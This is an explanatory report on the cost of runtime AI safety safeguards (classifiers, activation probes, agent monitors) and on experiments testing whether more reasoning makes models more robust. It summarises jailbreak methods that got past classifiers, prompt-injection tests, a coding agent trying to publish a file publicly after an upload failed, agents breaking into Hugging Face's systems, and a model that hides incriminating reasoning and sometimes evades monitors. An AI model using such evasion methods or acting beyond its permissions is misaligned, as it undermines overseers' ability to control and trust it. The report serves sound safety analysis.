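# Commercial pressure to cut inference-time safety spending in deployed AI products

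## How AI products spend computing on safety while they run

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of data to write text piece by piece. Developers make the product safer during training by teaching the model to decline dangerous requests. They add more protections at inference, which is when the trained model runs to serve a user. The model reasons about a request before answering, classifiers check what goes in and what comes out, and monitors watch what an agent does on a user's computer. The computing and waiting time that these runtime safeguards take up is inference-time safety spending. Buyers compare products on price and speed, so a provider that spends less on safeguards can charge less or answer faster.

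### Tokens, prices and waiting time

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In English, a token is about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers that sell access to a model usually charge by the token, with a higher rate for the output the model writes than for the input the customer sends. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10.

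Many models also deliberate, writing reasoning that never appears in the answer, and OpenAI bills this reasoning as output. Suppose a customer sends Astra a 1,000-token prompt and gets back a 500-token answer. At Astra's actual rates, the prompt costs 0.8 cents and the answer 2 cents. If the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, that would add 8 cents, bringing the bill to 10.8 cents. On its rate card for enterprise customers, OpenAI generally keeps the same rates at every level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model deliberates, so more deliberation raises the bill by adding tokens at the same rate.

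Latency, the time a user waits, has two common measures. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide from the chip maker, defines time to first token as the wait from sending a request until the first piece of output arrives, and end-to-end latency as the wait until the last piece arrives:

end-to-end latency = time to first token + generation time

A person reading a streamed answer, which appears as the model writes it, mostly notices the time to first token, while a program that needs the complete answer before continuing depends on the end-to-end latency.

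Reasoning complicates the measurement of time to first token, because the first token may be one that nobody wants to read. When a model returns its reasoning, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, counts the first reasoning token as the first token (*Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*). The firm's general *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore adds a "time to first answer token", which includes the time spent reasoning. In the firm's figures, published by the conference AI Engineer (2025), GPT-4.1 took a median of 4.7 seconds to return a full response, while o4-mini at high reasoning effort took over 40. Both models are old, but the comparison still gives an idea of how long a user may have to wait.

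*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft that has since expired, proposes measuring the delay from safeguards by running a system with them on and then off. Checks on the input lengthen the time to first token, and checks on the output lengthen the time to the full answer. The draft also separates the speed of the model engine alone from the speed of the whole service, including filters. Two accurate speed figures for the same model can therefore differ just because one leaves out the safeguards.

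### The path of a request

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to compile a report and upload it to the company's internal drive. Each safeguard described below usually runs at a particular point in such a task, though the order varies and few products need them all.

A classifier is a model or a small added component that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or not. An input classifier can act before the main model starts. Microsoft, for instance, runs both prompts and answers through a set of classifiers in its Azure cloud service. Providers often put a classifier that uses little computing in front of one that uses more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content that touches on the subject, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reads a written policy and reasons about whether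 that content breaks it.

A provider could also send sensitive requests to a more careful model. The routing could work as it does in an example system that OpenAI published for developers, where a triage agent hands each query to one of several specialist agents. If the more careful model is also more expensive, this safeguard costs a lot. At the list prices above, a token on Astra costs four times as much as a token on Sol.

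The chosen model then deliberates before answering. OpenAI trains its main reasoning models on the text of its safety policies so that they can weigh a request against those policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Models need to do this for a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner, but hardly for a request to compile a report.

Once the agent starts reading files and running commands, a monitor can read its reasoning or actions and flag or stop misbehaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The report request above comes from a real case in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report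 on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. Attackers got past a classifier that read only the answer by getting the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a classifier that addresses this by reading the answer together with the prompt. Reading both takes more computing, so Anthropic put a probe in front of it. The probe is a small component that uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the network already computes while it writes, so it takes very little extra computing. It screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. Because a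 false alarm at this stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal, Anthropic can make the probe more sensitive.

All of these safeguards depend on coverage, the share of a product's traffic or agent actions that a safeguard examines. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that in the company's toolkit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If a developer chains five agents and relies on these two checks, the middle three go unexamined. Checks on tools can fill the gap, but only for the tools the developer attaches them to. A company can also save money quietly by reducing coverage, because the safeguard stays in the product.

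### Checks that wait and checks that run alongside

A blocking check must finish before the product shows output or takes an action. A non-blocking check runs alongside or afterwards.

Suppose a model produces its first word after one second and its last after eight, and checking the complete answer takes half a second. The user can start reading after one second if the check is non-blocking, but only after eight and a half if it is blocking. Only half a second of the added wait comes from the check, and the other seven seconds come from giving up streaming. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, by default holds back one or more chunks of the answer, checks them and then releases them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Bedrock also offers an asynchronous mode.

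Showing output before safety checks finish reduces delay, but users may see harmful content. OpenAI's guardrails library uses blocking output checks by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming on, violating content "may briefly appear" before a check triggers. Microsoft gave customers a similar warning when it announced an asynchronous filter in 2023. A few seconds of exposure may be tolerable for a low-risk chatbot.

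Agents are a harder case, since a product can remove text from the screen but cannot always restore a deleted database. Yet OpenAI's agent toolkit runs input checks in parallel with the agent by default, the opposite of the default in its guardrails library. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the agent may already have run tools before a check fails. OpenAI advises developers to make the agent wait for the checks when starting it sooner would be too costly or risky, and to run them in parallel when low latency matters more. In Claude Code, the classifier reviews an action before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the company's server takes on the review and returns no verdict, the product refuses the action.

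A blocking input check finishes before the main model starts, so stopping a request saves the whole cost of answering it. Running the check in parallel with the model saves time on every harmless request but wastes computing on the bad ones. A provider whose customers complain about speed might well choose the parallel check, while one whose costs are too high might choose the blocking check.

### Safety bought once and safety bought with every use

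Safety training is a fixed cost, which the company pays once per model and spreads over all the tokens the model later processes. If the training costs $10 million (again an invented figure) and the model processes 100 trillion tokens, the training costs 10 cents per million tokens. With ten times the use, it costs 1 cent. Runtime safeguards that cost 80 cents of computing per million tokens would still cost 80 cents at the higher volume, apart from any savings from running them at scale.

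Providers can to some extent choose whether to pay for safety checks upfront or at each use. To build a traditional classifier, a company labels thousands of examples and trains on them. The classifier is then fast and cheap to run, but the company has to retrain it when the policy changes. A reasoning classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time it runs, so the company can change the policy without retraining, but each check takes longer and costs more. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. For a stable, well-understood risk, a traditional classifier may therefore be both better and cheaper. Deliberation involves both kinds of cost, because the company pays once to teach the model its policies and someone pays for the reasoning each time.

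Price competition should put more pressure on spending for runtime safeguards than on spending for safety training. This is an inference from ordinary economics, not a finding about AI companies. By the time a company deploys a model, it has already paid for the safety training, but it pays for runtime safeguards on every request. If a rival undercuts its price, trimming those safeguards saves money the same day and may only require changing a setting, while trimming safety training saves nothing until the next model. The difference is limited because companies replace their models often, and one that expects thin margins may also spend less on the next round of safety training.

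The incentive to cut safety computing also depends on who pays for it. A customer who pays for reasoning by the token can save money by reducing it, while the provider earns revenue on each reasoning token. When the provider pays for a safeguard, the provider has the incentive to cut it. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for the extra tokens that the monitor's classifier uses. Anthropic, rather than those users, would now save money if the monitor were switched off.

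### Safety overhead and the provider's margin

Safety overhead, written s, is the extra computing for safeguards as a percentage of the computing the product would need without them. Companies sometimes report safety's share of total computing instead, which is a smaller number for the same spending:

share of total = s / (1 + s)

An overhead of 20% means that safety takes 16.7% of total compute, since 20 parts in 120 go to safety. The overhead s equals this share divided by one minus the share. OpenAI reports that safety took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches, which is an overhead of about 19%. The roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers is already an overhead.

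The measure counts computing but not waiting time, so a safeguard that uses very little computing can still delay an answer. It is also hard to apply to deliberation, because a model may use the same reasoning to solve the user's problem and to weigh whether to help.

What an overhead does to a business depends on gross margin, the share of the price that remains after the cost of serving. With a price p and a serving cost c before safeguards, both per million tokens:

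gross margin = 1 − c(1 + s) / p

All the numbers in this table are invented, with a price of $10 per million tokens throughout.

| Serving cost before safeguards | Safety overhead | Serving cost with safeguards | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0% | $4.00 | 60% |
| $4 | 1% | $4.04 | 59.6% |
| $4 | 20% | $4.80 | 52% |
| $9 | 0% | $9.00 | 10% |
| $9 | 1% | $9.09 | 9.1% |
| $9 | 20% | $10.80 | −8% |

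With a 20% overhead, the provider with the $4 cost still keeps more than half of its price as margin. The provider with the $9 cost goes from a 10% margin to an 8% loss, and it would lose money at any overhead above about 11%. At an overhead of 1%, neither provider would gain much by dropping the safeguard.

A price war can move a company from the comfortable position towards the tight one even if its costs don't change. If the price in the $4 case falls from $10 to $5, the margin before safeguards falls to 20%, and a 20% overhead reduces it to 4%. The safeguards still cost 80 cents per million tokens, but that is now four-fifths of the profit before safeguards, up from a bit over an eighth.

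### Two questions, and what evidence can settle them

Will providers keep spending computing on safety at inference under this kind of competition? Should laws or company frameworks set a minimum safety budget, meaning the least computing, coverage or deliberation a provider must devote to safety?

The arithmetic shows that much depends on the size of s, which can only be found by measuring costs. Those measurements are of little use without experiments on how much the computing improves safety, since cutting a safeguard that does nothing is no loss. Product documentation shows who controls the settings and what the defaults are, but not how customers use them. Cases in which companies cut or raised their spending are the closest thing to direct evidence of commercial pressure, but they are few, and companies choose what to disclose. Market data can show whether buyers pay for safety and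 whether they can check that they got it. Economic models predict when competition should reduce safety, given assumptions that the other evidence may or may not support. On the question of a minimum, legal texts and company frameworks set out what providers already have to do, and policy proposals show what a rule might measure and how a provider could get around it.

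## Measurements of what runtime safeguards cost

Anthropic has published the overhead of its classifiers against jailbreaks at several stages of their development. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The classifiers' overhead fell from 23.7% to roughly 1% within about a year. OpenAI has published figures of about 20% for each of two broader safeguards.

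### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content a model may and may not produce. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic used its model Claude to generate many prompts and answers from the list, then trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on them. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

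In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated automatically. Adding classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers. That is about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few for Anthropic to rule out chance.

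The 23.7% figure already reflected one round of computing savings. An earlier prototype had withstood 183 people who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing to be practical in a product. Anthropic reduced both problems and tested the new version on automated prompts, where it did about as well. Because people had attacked only the prototype, these results don't establish how much the savings weakened security.

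Anthropic then put a guarded model online for a week in February 2025. Of 339 serious attackers, four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of questions. The test was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out.

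### How the overhead fell to about 1%

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system, starting with its weaknesses. Some attackers had split a harmful question across several harmless-looking functions in a long piece of code, then told the model to reassemble and answer it, so the question reached the input classifier only in fragments. Others used code words such as "food flavorings" to get past the output classifier.

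The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. A very small model had previously read the answers. Now a larger one, adapted from Claude Haiku 3.5, had to read them as well as the prompts, which increased the computing needed for the safeguard by 50%.

To bring the cost down, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. The cost of such a cascade is:

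cascade cost = first-stage cost + escalation rate × second-stage cost

The second-stage cost here is what the stronger classifier would cost if it read all traffic. Call that 1. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much, and it escalated around 10% of traffic:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The cascade therefore costs 43% as much as running the strong classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of this because it reads every exchange. Replacing it with something nearly free would remove most of the cascade's cost, while making the strong classifier cheaper would save little.

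The measured cost fell by a factor of 5.4, while the formula suggests 2.3. The team had also moved to a newer small model and streamlined the software around it, and the updated strong classifier alone cut the cost threefold. The cascade therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8, so routine engineering reduced the cost more than the new design did at this step.

The replacement for the cheap classifier was the probe on the main model's activations. For each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

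p(harmful) = σ(W · activations + b)

W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

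A probe this simple can overreact to a single odd token, so the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training. The labels also applied to whole exchanges, so a conversation that started with ordinary chemistry and ended with a nerve agent would be labelled "harmful" from the beginning. The team therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could still treat the opening as harmless.

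On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, the probe caught more attacks than the cheap classifier and almost as many as the strong one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the scores of the probe and the strong classifier worked better than using either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes.

The finished system combines the probe with a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran it in shadow mode, alongside the live product, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. Since the first stage costs practically nothing, the formula gives 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.43.

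### The trade-off between cost, refusals and security

The team compared all four systems on compute use, refusals and the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid testers found. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing for the safeguard (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Vulnerabilities found |
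|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Finished system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 in 198,000 |

The computing column compares each safeguard with the previous generation of classifiers, so the 3.5 means 3.5% of their compute, not a 3.5% overhead on the protected model. If the previous generation's overhead was near the original 23.7%, the finished system's would be about 0.8%, consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

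The evidence that the cost fell is good, since the formula reproduces the main steps from the escalation rates. The evidence that security improved at the same time is weaker. If the finished system had been as vulnerable as the last generation, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and the bounty payments when it tested the cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Still, testers spent over 1,700 hours on the finished system and found no universal jailbreak, so there is no sign that the saving reduced security.

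The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from the original system's 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the finished system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. A refusal requires no extra computing, but it may lose the provider a customer. At 0.05%, a product with 10 million requests a day (an invented figure) would refuse 5,000 of them.

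Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while the shadow trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same classifier adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model, so a 1% overhead becomes 5% if the model costs a fifth as much to run.

Escalation matters just as much. The table below applies the formula to an assumed strong classifier that would add 20% if it read everything.

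| Escalation rate | Overhead with a first stage at a third of the cost | Overhead with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 2% |
| 30% | 12.7% | 6% |
| 100% | 26.7% | 20% |

A probe keeps overhead near 1% only when very little traffic looks suspicious. Questions about nerve agents are rare among ordinary requests, so an escalation rate of 5.5% is achievable. That rate may be harder to reach in cybersecurity, because a programmer testing a company's own defences can look much like an intruder.

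### OpenAI's 16% for safety reasoning

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute (an overhead of 19.0%) in some launches. OpenAI often starts a new product with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for Safety Reasoner, the model that checks content against them, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks. A year after launch, a product may well use a smaller share. OpenAI doesn't say which launches reached 16%, or whether "total compute" means everything the product used. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos step by step as OpenAI's image generator and its video model, Sora 2, produce them, and the compute needed to check video may be a poor guide to the compute needed to check a chatbot.

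The overhead of a reasoning classifier depends on the length of the exchange it checks. In the earlier example, the prompt is 1,000 tokens and the answer is 500. If output tokens cost five times as much to process as input tokens, the ratio in Astra's prices, the main model's work is equivalent to 3,500 input tokens. If the safety model costs a tenth as much per token, reads a 2,000-token policy along with the exchange, and writes 300 tokens of reasoning, its work is equivalent to 500 of the main model's input tokens, an overhead of 14%.

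For a short exchange of 100 tokens each way, the same check would add 62% overhead, because the policy and the reasoning stay the same length. Storing the processed policy between checks would reduce this, but the model would still have to generate new reasoning each time. It therefore makes sense that OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should read. The company also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously in some cases, which reduces waiting time but not computation.

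### What OpenAI's 20% for monitoring covers

OpenAI gave its other figure in August 2026, when it expanded monitoring after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored" and adds that the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. Headlines reported a 20% overhead for safety monitoring without that qualification, which could easily leave the impression that every ChatGPT answer had become a fifth more expensive to produce.

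At that point, OpenAI required the monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference because the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. OpenAI also required the monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, but it had not yet released Astra. The 20% is therefore relative to training and internal use, not customer traffic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for this overhead.

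OpenAI's monitoring runs classifiers on the model's activations at every token. These pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The agent doesn't wait for these checks, so they add computing without slowing it down.

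OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customer traffic a few weeks later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, describes misalignment monitoring of all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". Because the external system parallels the internal one, 20% is a reasonable first guess for customers' agents, but the actual figure could be quite different. Customers' tasks may be shorter and more routine than training runs, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from after the launch, describes monitoring of external use as partial and with adjustments.

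### Putting the figures on one footing

The next table converts every figure into both measures, overhead and share of the total.

| Safeguard | Overhead | Share of total | What the percentage refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 19.2% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | about 1% | about 1% | Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, by calculation |
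| Safety Reasoner, 2025 | up to 19.0% | up to 16% | "Total compute" in some launches |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring, 2026 | about 20% | about 16.7% | Only the inference that OpenAI monitors |

Three of the four are now within five percentage points of each other, but this is partly a coincidence. Anthropic's percentages describe classifiers for a few kinds of weapons, applied to all of a model's traffic. OpenAI's monitoring looks for any unauthorised behaviour, but only in the part of the company's computing that it covers. To get from such a figure to the whole company, one has to multiply by coverage:

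overall overhead = coverage × overhead on what the safeguard examines

Coverage here means the share of computing, not of requests. If OpenAI monitored 30% of its inference, a 20% overhead on that part would be 6% overall. The August post doesn't give the coverage, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual overall overhead.

The figures also can't simply be added up, because a well-designed product that runs jailbreak classifiers, a reasoning classifier and an agent monitor at once could use the same probe for several of them. None of the four figures isolates the cost of the main model's deliberation about safety, which could be larger than any of them for a difficult request.

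### What outsiders can check

All these numbers come from the companies that run the safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its classifiers cost little. OpenAI's interests are less clear, since a high figure could make the company look responsible to the public but also make investors worry about its expenses. An outsider can't switch off either company's production classifiers to compare the cost with and without them.

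A rough check is still possible for a classifier that runs as a separate model. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, the approximation that Cunningham and colleagues use. A 27-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 54 billion operations per token, and a 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads each token once needs 8 billion. The overhead is 8 / 54, or 15%. More generally, for a classifier that reads everything and writes almost nothing:

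overhead ≈ size of the classifier / size of the guarded model

For models that use only part of their network on each token, the relevant size is that of the active part. The estimate doesn't account for hardware efficiency or latency, but it makes Anthropic's original 23.7% look plausible for a classifier that reads everything.

A 4-billion-parameter classifier would add a 50% overhead to a model with 8 billion parameters, but only 1% to one with 400 billion. Small models compete largely on price and speed, so the overhead would be highest for the products with the least room for it. A probe largely avoids this problem because it shrinks along with the model it reads.

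A probe needs the model's activations, which a business has if it runs an open model on its own machines but usually not if it buys access to a model through a provider. A company that builds an app on someone else's closed model and wants its own checks has to run a separate classifier, so a safeguard at 1% may not be available to it. It can at least measure the overhead of such a classifier. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a public counterpart of Safety Reasoner, in two sizes that anyone with suitable hardware can run and time.

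### Will engineering make the overhead negligible?

Anthropic's experience is the best argument that other safeguards will also come to need less computing. The computing its safeguard used fell more than fortyfold between the exchange classifier and the finished system, and only part of that reduction came from an idea specific to weapons. Newer small models, better software and first stages that use little computing should help with almost any classifier. At an overhead of 1%, price competition is unlikely to be a reason to remove the safeguard.

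But the 1% overhead is for blocking a narrow set of harms, for which Anthropic could write down what the classifiers should block and generate any number of examples. Suppose a company added nine more categories of harm, and the probes escalated a different 5.5% of traffic for each. The probes would still use almost no extra compute, but 55% of traffic would go to the strong classifier, and the overhead would rise tenfold, to about 10%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because one suspicious request may fall into several categories.

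Monitoring agents is harder still, because the developer is looking for unintended behaviour that may take a form nobody has seen. It can take far more work than recognising a recipe for a nerve agent, since a monitor may have to reconstruct the whole task to judge a single action. Deleting a file, for example, can be right or wrong depending on what the user asked for an hour earlier.

OpenAI's system already had probes and several stages in August, so the 20% figure also doesn't describe an early version without Anthropic's techniques. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, lists four layers: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex,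 OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. For these, the escalation rate is in effect 100%, so the probes save no compute.

Where the probes run, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they clear because, according to Diario TI, it is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes escalated 5.5% of activity, as in Anthropic's system, the random sample would raise the total to 10.2% and nearly double the cost of the reviewer. With more evidence that the probes work, OpenAI could shrink the sample and send more of its sensitive traffic through them.

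More capable models could make safeguards more expensive. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. If reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what an agent is doing, monitors will have to examine more of its actions to provide the same assurance. Costs can also rise as attackers adapt. The exchange classifier that closed the gaps in Anthropic's earlier system was initially 50% more expensive, though later savings outweighed the increase.

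When the harm is well defined and the company has access to its model's activations, safeguards already add almost no overhead. For agents, the overhead will probably fall from 20% but remain large enough to matter to a provider with thin margins, so a rule that set safety spending as a fixed percentage would have to treat the two cases differently. Some of the remaining overhead comes from testing whether the cheaper checks work. If having the reviewer model read everything adds 20%, having it read the random 5% sample alone adds about 1%, as much as Anthropic's entire classifier system.

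## Experiments on whether more reasoning makes models safer

When a model reasons less, the amount of safety the product loses depends on the request. In experiments since January 2025, extra reasoning helped most when a clear rule applied but the model had to work out that it did. It made little difference when the request was openly harmful. Longer reasoning also gives a monitor more to read.

### OpenAI's tests on o1

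Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models that are now long out of date. They varied how long the models reasoned and measured how often attacks succeeded. They didn't train the models against these attacks or tell them which attacks to expect, so any improvement came from the reasoning.

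Many of the tasks were deliberately artificial. The team gave a model a sum to solve and told it to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to produce a wrong answer, such as 42. This made it clear whether an attack had worked, which is harder to judge when a model is asked for dangerous advice. The team also varied the attacker's strength, for instance by lengthening the passage or giving an automated attacker up to 25 attempts. Stronger attackers succeeded more often, but at a given attacker strength, more reasoning generally reduced the success rate towards zero. The same happened in most settings when a model answered questions from a web page with planted instructions, the test closest to an agent's everyday work.

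The decline wasn't always smooth. With very little reasoning, a model sometimes failed to follow the attacker's more complicated instructions, so a little more reasoning at first helped the attacker. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the longest reasoning than on those of median length. In some of these long responses, the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. Long reasoning therefore isn't necessarily careful, even if raising the effort helps on average.

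More reasoning didn't help models resist an automated attacker that could reword requests for harmful help. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning tested. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. If a reworded request asks only for general information, answering it may break no policy, but the automatic grader still counts the answer as a success for the attacker. If they are right, the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps. Against a fixed set of common jailbreaks, the models' resistance rose almost steadily with more reasoning.

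Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level, and the team then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Success rate of prompts from the other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 36% | 11.0 |
| Second | 30% | 16.8 |
| Third | 21% | 15.6 |
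| Fourth | 20% | 15.9 |
| Highest | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest reasoning level is clearly the weakest, but the ranking of the others is less certain. Each level was tested on 80 prompts, so the differences between 21%, 20% and 19% are one prompt each. The success rates also slightly exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had already worked against a model with more reasoning, while the highest was tested only on prompts that had worked against a model with less.

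Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could make o1-mini easier to fool by getting it to reason less. This worked less well on the larger o1-preview. A company that lowers reasoning effort to save money puts the model in a similar position for every user, without the attacker having to do anything.

### Replies from researchers using open models

OpenAI had tested only its own closed models, so other researchers checked whether the results held for models from elsewhere. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the amount of reasoning directly, cutting a model off and asking for its answer if it reached its reasoning budget, and adding the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped early.

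QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The same increase raised how often it kept a secret contained in its instructions from around 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt gave the model an explicit rule to apply. Extra reasoning had almost no effect on refusals of openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

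These gains apply when an attacker sees only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning itself contained the secret, the planted instruction or harmful content, and here longer reasoning made things worse. For planted instructions, the share of cases in which the reasoning of one 14-billion-parameter model stayed clean fell from about 90% to below 20%. A model may write out a password while working out that it must not reveal it. If each token carries at least a small risk p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that this happens somewhere in L tokens is:

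chance of exposure ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 per token, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password in the reasoning is compromised as soon as someone reads it, but an instruction that the model considers and rejects may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning solves much of the problem unless the model can call tools while it reasons, because a bad step can then have an effect before the reasoning ends. A provider that shows users the model's reasoning, or lets the model act while reasoning, can't assume that more reasoning is safer.

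Extra reasoning also gave limited protection against attacks that used images. OpenAI's team tested pictures with small changes designed to fool an image model, and the attacks' success rate fell from 46% initially to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that a model benefits from extra reasoning only if it can already make some sense of the attacked input.

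To test this, they compared three vision models that had received no, some or extensive training on attacked images. They told each model to ignore any text in a picture, then let an attacker adjust the pixels to make the model repeat that text. They scored resistance by how improbable the attacker's text remained as the model's output, with a higher score meaning better resistance. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the instruction raised the score of the most extensively trained model from 12.4 to 21.1. It barely changed the score of the model with some training (7.0 to 7.2), and the attack succeeded on the untrained model despite the instruction.

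The researchers then tried longer reasoning on a larger model, but it helped little until they retrained the model's image component on pictures altered to cause errors. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, the original model mentioned the insect's snout four times, concluded that it wasn't there and gave the wrong answer. A company therefore can't simply swap the fixed cost of safety training for the running cost of reasoning, or the reverse. The better it trains its model, the more it gets from each token of reasoning and the more it loses by cutting that reasoning.

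### Harm that a model has to piece together

A more recent test, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the work that companies now sell, in which a model reads long documents or code. The researchers rewrote 100 harmful requests so that no single passage contained the whole request. The final question was neutral, and the model could recognise the harm only by combining information from different places, sometimes across 64,000 tokens of unrelated text.

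Across 15 models, an average of at least 95% of responses were safe when the text contained the request in plain words, even at the longest length. At that length, only 40% to 45% were safe when the model had to piece the request together. Missing the relevant passages doesn't fully explain the lower rate, because OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless requests in a matching test.

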